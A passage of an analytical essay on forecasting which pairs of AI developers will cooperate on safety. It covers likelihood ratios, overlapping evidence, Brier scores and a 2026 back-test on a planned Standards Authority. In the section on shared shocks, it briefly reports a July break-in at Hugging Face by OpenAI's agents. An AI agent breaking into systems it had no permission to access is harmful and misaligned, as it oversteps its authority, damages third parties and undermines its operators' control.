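| Joint patent or cross-licence | 2 | 1–3 |
| A year or more of joint work in a small committee | 1.3 | 1–1.6 |
| Several joint papers by small teams | 1.25 | 1–1.5 |
| Several moves by senior safety staff | 1.2 | 1–1.5 |
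| Shared committee membership | 1.1 | 1–1.2 |
| Position paper with dozens of authors | 1.05 | 1–1.1 |
| No joint paper and no shared committee | 0.9 | 0.8–1 |
| Trade-secret suit against the rival | 0.8 | 0.6–1 |
| Suit to remove the rival's leaders | 0.5 | 0.3–0.9 |

Only the last range excludes 1, so for every other row it is possible that the trace is no help at all.

### Traces that overlap

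Suppose the base rate is 10% and a pair has two traces, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. If the traces are independent, the odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of 31%. If the second trace only repeats the first, the odds rise only to 2:9, or 18%. A forecaster who ignores the overlap would overstate the probability by 13 percentage points.

Most real cases lie between the two. The correct ratio for a second trace is calculated only among pairs that already have the first. Suppose that 10 of 100 pairs cooperate. Joint papers link 6 of those 10 and 27 of the other 90. Shared committees link the same numbers of pairs, so each trace has a ratio of 2 by itself. Of the pairs with a paper, 5 of the 6 that cooperate also share a committee, as do 18 of the 27 that don't. The committee's ratio among pairs with a paper is therefore 5/6 divided by 18/27, or 1.25. Using 2 for the paper and 1.25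 for the committee gives a forecast of 22%, which matches the direct count of 5 cooperating pairs among the 23 with both traces.

Nobody has such a table for AI developers, so the forecaster has to ask where each piece of evidence came from. xAI sued over its engineers leaving for OpenAI, so the staff moves and the lawsuit had the same origin. Three signatories of the 41-author paper on monitoring models' reasoning later worked at OpenAI, so some of the same people would appear in both the paper and a count of staff moves. Papers and committees can also share a cause without sharing people, because some companies join most collaborations.

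Taking only the strongest ratio in each group is the cautious choice. If the traces seem to overlap by about half, a forecaster could also multiply by the square root of the weaker ratio. In the example with two ratios of 2, that gives odds of 2.83 to 9, or 24%.

### The Brier score

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a way to score weather forecasts in 1950, and it works for any event that either happens or doesn't:

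Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. Forecasting 50% every time scores 0.25. Brier's original version also adds the squared error for the event not happening, which doubles every figure, so interpreting a published score requires knowing which version it uses.

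Suppose a forecaster gives three pairs chances of 60%, 30% and 10%, and only the 60% pair cooperates. The squared errors are 0.16, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.087. A forecaster who gave all three pairs 33% would have scored 0.22.

Forecasters can't expect to gain by exaggerating. If the true chance is p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is:

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The left-hand part is unavoidable, and the right-hand part is smallest when q equals p. At a true chance of 20%, the best possible expected score is 0.16, so a single bad score doesn't prove that the forecast was bad.

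### Four questions about 2026

An analyst can back-test the method on the five frontier developers by starting from 31 December 2025 and predicting what each of the ten pairs will do in 2026, though the result depends on the forecasting question.

| Question about each pair | Pairs for which the answer is yes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Did both sign the White House accord? | All ten | 100% |
| Are both planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI? | Anthropic–Google, Anthropic–OpenAI, Google–OpenAI | 30% |
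| Did both sign the Paris Call? | Anthropic–OpenAI | 10% |
| Had both joined a working Standards Authority by 6 December? | None | 0% |

The Paris row needed checking because the published lists of signatories differ. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists ten companies and six countries. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) lists nine countries, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but only nine companies, omitting Japan's Sakana AI. Of the five developers, Anthropic and OpenAI are on both lists, and Google, Meta and xAI are on neither. The discrepancy therefore doesn't change the result for these five, but it could matter if a forecaster included smaller developers. Anyone running such a test should save a dated copy of the list they use to settle the question.

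The two pledges also show how unstable a base rate can be. By the end of 2025, governments had asked the five leading developers to sign at least three safety pledges. All but xAI signed the White House commitments of 2023, and all five signed the commitments made at the Seoul summit in 2024. In 2025, all but Meta accepted the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Four companies make six pairs and five make ten, so both companies in a pair signed in 6 + 10 + 6, or 22, of 30 possible cases, which is 73%.

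A forecaster who gave every pair of developers a 73% chance of signing the next pledge would have scored 0.07 on the White House accord and 0.49 on the Paris Call, using the same precedents and method for both. The first score is excellent, but the second is much worse than the forecaster would have got by saying 50% for every pair. No trace between two developers could have been used to predict this difference.

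### What the traces pointed to

The question about the Standards Authority is the best one for testing the traces, because only some pairs of companies are planning it. Its base rate has to come from cooperation that the companies organised themselves. Ten pairs over the three years from 2023 to 2025 make 30 pair-years. Three pairs cooperated in founding the Frontier Model Forum and one in the mutual tests of 2025, which gives 4 in 30, or 13%. Adding Meta's entry into the Forum and the members' information-sharing agreement raises the figure to 12 in 30, or 40%. Anthropic and OpenAI did two of these things in 2025, but a pair can count only once a year. A standards body with outside audits would require more of the companies than any of these did, so 20% seems a reasonable middle value.

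The freeze excludes the patent-sharing scheme that Anthropic and Meta helped to found in April 2026 and Anthropic's contract with SpaceX from that May. It also excludes most patent applications filed after about June 2024, which were still unpublished. The table below shows the remaining evidence. The committee column covers the four technical bodies examined earlier, using the rosters then available, and companies that joined later could change it. Nobody has reported a joint patent for any pair.

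| Pair | Both on the 41-author paper | Technical bodies shared | Known staff moves | Disputes in court | Forecast | Planning the Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic–Google | Yes | 3 | Mostly towards Anthropic | 0 | 23% | Yes |
| Anthropic–OpenAI | Yes | 3 | Mostly towards Anthropic | 0 | 23% | Yes |
| Google–OpenAI | Yes | 4 | No published count | 0 | 22% | Yes |
| Google–Meta | Yes | 2 | No published count | 0 | 22% | No |
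| Meta–OpenAI | Yes | 2 | A group recruited by Meta | 0 | 22% | No |
| Anthropic–Meta | Yes | 1 | No published count | 0 | 22% | No |
| Anthropic–xAI | No | 0 | No published count | 0 | 18% | No |
| Google–xAI | No | 0 | No published count | 0 | 18% | No |
| Meta–xAI | No | 0 | No published count | 0 | 18% | No |
| OpenAI–xAI | No | 0 | Eight to OpenAI, disputed | 3 | 11% | No |

Each forecast uses one ratio. For Anthropic and OpenAI, it is the 1.2 for staff moves. The paper, the committees and the moves may all reflect the same interest in safety, so multiplying their ratios could count that interest more than once. Odds of 1 to 4 become 1.2 to 4, or 23%. Multiplying all three ratios would have given 26%. For OpenAI and xAI, only the ratio for Musk's attempt to remove OpenAI's leaders applies.

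No pair outside the plan has a higher forecast than a pair inside it, but the forecasts hardly differ. They score 0.205, compared with 0.220 for giving every pair 20%, an improvement of about 7%. Google and OpenAI, which did cooperate, get the same 22% as three pairs that did not. Google and OpenAI share more committees than any other pair, but the method gives no extra weight to additional committees, and nobody has published a count of staff moves between the two companies.

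The forecast for Anthropic and OpenAI depends more on the base rate than on the ratio for staff moves. If the base rate varies from 13% to 40%, the forecast ranges from 16% to 44%. If the base rate stays at 20% and the ratio for staff moves varies from 1 to 1.5, the forecast ranges only from 20% to 27%. Finding better precedents would probably improve the forecast more than spending the same amount of time counting papers.

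Of the individual traces, the number of shared committees best separated the pairs that are planning the Authority from those that are not. The three pairs that share at least three bodies are exactly the three that are planning it. However, this result depends on the Agentic AI Foundation, which began in December 2025. If the data had stopped at the end of November, Google and Meta would have shared as many bodies as Anthropic and Google, and no threshold would have separated the two groups.

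Staff moves pointed the right way for two of the three cooperating pairs, and the lawsuits did so for one of the seven others. Patents gave no evidence about any pair. The 41-author paper and sharing at least one committee each only set xAI apart from everyone else, so these two traces overlap completely and pick out the same six pairs. Three of those six pairs are planning the Authority, so the correct probability for a pair with both traces is 50%. Each trace has a likelihood ratio of 2.3 in these data, and someone who started from the true rate of 30% and multiplied the odds by both ratios would arrive at 70%.

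The two developers that signed in Paris were the same two that had tested each other's models in 2025. Those tests were themselves safety cooperation, unlike traces such as joint papers, patents, staff moves and lawsuits. Past cooperation may well predict future cooperation better than these traces do, as past alliances did in studies of other industries, but one pair is very little evidence.

The back-test was also easier than a real forecast would have been, because the likelihood ratios were chosen in December 2026, when everybody knew which companies were planning the Authority. A forecaster in 2025 might have given more weight to Meta's membership in the Forum, or treated the commercial quarrel between Anthropic and OpenAI that August as a reason for doubt.

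### How easily luck produces a good fit

A trace that picks out exactly the right three pairs looks impressive, because there are 120 ways to choose three pairs from ten:

10 × 9 × 8 / (3 × 2 × 1) = 120

But all three pairs came from one plan by three companies. A trace that links three of the five companies therefore has a 1 in 10 chance of matching all three pairs by luck, as with the committee rosters.

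Someone who already knew that xAI joins very little would have an even higher chance of a match. The other four companies form only four possible trios, so a random pick would match a quarter of the time.

Trying many traces makes it likely that at least one will match by chance. Papers can be counted in total, by senior authors or by subject, and there are several committees to choose from. If seven independent traces each link three companies, and each has a 10% chance of matching perfectly by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%. The two committee rosters that match are not independent, so they don't count as two successes.

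The Brier score has the same weakness, because it averages ten squared errors here whose outcomes all come from one agreement. If Meta had joined the plan, six pairs would have cooperated instead of three, and the trace forecast's score would have risen from about 0.21 to about 0.38.

### Ties made for show

Companies that know which ties outsiders count can create them for show. An executive facing a hearing or a share sale could get credit for cooperation with little effort or expense by adding a few names to a rival's position paper or paying a small membership fee.

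Suppose that 60% of cooperating pairs and 30% of other pairs have a trace, a ratio of 2. If half of the pairs without the trace in each group then create one for show, the shares rise to 80% and 65%. The ratio falls to about 1.2, so the trace becomes much less useful for forecasting cooperation.

| Who stages the trace | Cooperating pairs with it | Other pairs with it | Ratio if present | Ratio if absent |
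|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60% | 30% | 2 | 0.57 |
| Half of all pairs without it | 80% | 65% | 1.23 | 0.57 |
| Half of the other pairs without it | 60% | 65% | 0.92 | 1.14 |

If all pairs of companies are equally likely to stage the trace, its presence tells us much less about whether they will cooperate, but its absence is as informative as before. The opposite happens when all companies become equally secretive. If only companies with no intention of cooperating stage the trace, it becomes slight evidence against cooperation.

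No developer is known to have written a paper or joined a committee to mislead forecasters, but public displays of unity are fairly common. Duball reports that after the White House lunch in September 2026, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said developers were "moving together as one". OpenAI and xAI were opposing each other in court at the time.

A tie that appears shortly before a hearing, or soon after someone publishes a ranking of cooperative companies, should get a lower likelihood ratio than one that has existed for years, because it may be for show. The forecaster can also check whether the tie led to work that is hard to fake, such as a committee member editing a document for 18 months.

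Forecasters could make it harder for companies to stage ties by keeping their ratios private until the closing date, but then readers would have to trust that nobody altered them. Forecasters could address this by publishing a hash of the file containing the ratios, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file, and releasing the file itself later. The hash would show that the ratios came before the outcome without revealing which ties count most in the forecast.

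### Contacts that leave no record

The talks about a standards body began in private, as The Information reported, so a forecaster checking papers and patents in August 2026 would have found nothing new.

Some contact between the five companies also goes through people outside them. 李 reports that the planners' list of possible scientific advisers for the Authority included Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation group METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests models. The planners had not yet approached everyone on the list. People in such positions may know staff at several developers, but a table of company pairs leaves them out. In Gulati's early study, companies with a common partner were more likely to form a first alliance, so it would make sense to record which evaluators,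 advisers and funders each pair shares.

Joint papers, patents, staff moves and lawsuits will always leave out chance meetings. Mark Zuckerberg and Mike Johnson, whose conversation led to the White House accord, were sitting next to each other at a state dinner, according to Stan. The accord joined all ten pairs within about a week.

Because of these gaps, the forecaster should give news of private talks more weight than all five traces together once two reliable sources confirm it. By then the forecaster is following events more than predicting them, but ignoring the news to stick to the method would make the forecast worse.

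### One shock that moves every company

The ten forecasts assume that whether a pair cooperates depends on something about that pair, but much of what happened in 2026 had causes outside the pairs. Duball describes the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as setting off the latest push for safety. Stan reports that 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI on 22 September. The Standards Authority plan became public two days later, and the White House accord followed within the week.

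Outsiders could not have predicted this from the traces available at the end of 2025. There may have been signs inside OpenAI. Duball cites a New York Times report that managers there had ignored staff worries about the security of its models months before the hack, but those worries appeared in company emails that no outsider could read at the time.

If such an event doubles or triples the odds of cooperation, as the cases of nuclear power and refrigerants tentatively suggest, a forecast of 20% for every pair should have risen to between 33% and 43% in the summer of 2026. Giving all ten pairs 33% would have scored 0.211 on the Standards Authority question. That is almost as good as the 0.205 from all the traces, and it requires no knowledge of individual pairs. Applying both adjustments improves the score to 0.190.

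A practical approach is to publish two forecasts for each pair, one for a year with a serious shared incident and one for a year without, plus the probability of such an incident. Suppose the forecaster gives a pair 17% without an incident and 38% with one, and puts the chance of an incident that year at one in seven. The overall forecast is (6 × 17% + 38%) / 7, or 20%. If an incident then happens, readers already have the revised forecast of 38%, and the forecaster can't change the incident's estimated effect afterwards to fit the outcome.

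One year's score is also a poor test of a forecaster, because companies responding to the same event will tend to cooperate, or not, at the same time. Even if 20% is the correct long-run average, a forecaster who gives every pair 20% will score well in quiet years and badly in the most important year, when many pairs cooperate at once.

### Data that would help

The easiest improvement would be to keep better records of the existing traces. Somebody could publish a yearly count of joint papers for each of the ten pairs, separating small-team papers from position papers, and a yearly list of safety-paper authors and their employers. The technical bodies could publish attendance lists and the names of document editors. The largest gap in the back-test was that six of the ten pairs had no count of staff moves.

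The outcome is also poorly recorded. The Frontier Model Forum could publish how many warnings its members exchanged in a year, and how many pairs of members exchanged at least one, without revealing their contents. An independent accountant could do the counting, as one did with the refrigerant makers' lists of impurities. These figures would replace the "unknown" now recorded for the most relevant agreement of the past three years.

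The evidence includes almost no cases in which developers failed to cooperate. Nobody keeps a list of safety talks between developers that collapsed, or of incidents after which companies took no joint action. Without one, a forecaster can describe the signs that came before cooperation but can't tell how often the same signs appeared and no cooperation followed. Former employees and court documents may eventually supply some of these cases.

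Adding more companies would help too. Ten developers make 45 pairs, and the Paris Call already gives outcomes for Cohere, Microsoft and Mistral. But smaller developers differ from the largest ones in many ways, so a trace might seem to predict cooperation when it only reflects company size. The forecaster would have to compare pairs of similar size.

Even with perfect records, the traces would be hard to test because their effects are so small. To tell a true rate of 23% from one of 20% with the usual 95% confidence takes roughly:

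1.96² × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.03² ≈ 680 independent pair-years

Five developers form ten pairs, which give ten pair-years of data a year, so the test would take 68 years. With ten developers it would take about 15. The wait would be longer in practice because a shared incident or a single agreement affects many pairs at once. Larger effects need far less data: by the same formula, telling 40% from 20% takes only about 15 independent pair-years. Researchers would therefore do better to look for a few strong signs, such as signed agreements to share staff or test unreleased models, than to refine the ratios for weak ones.
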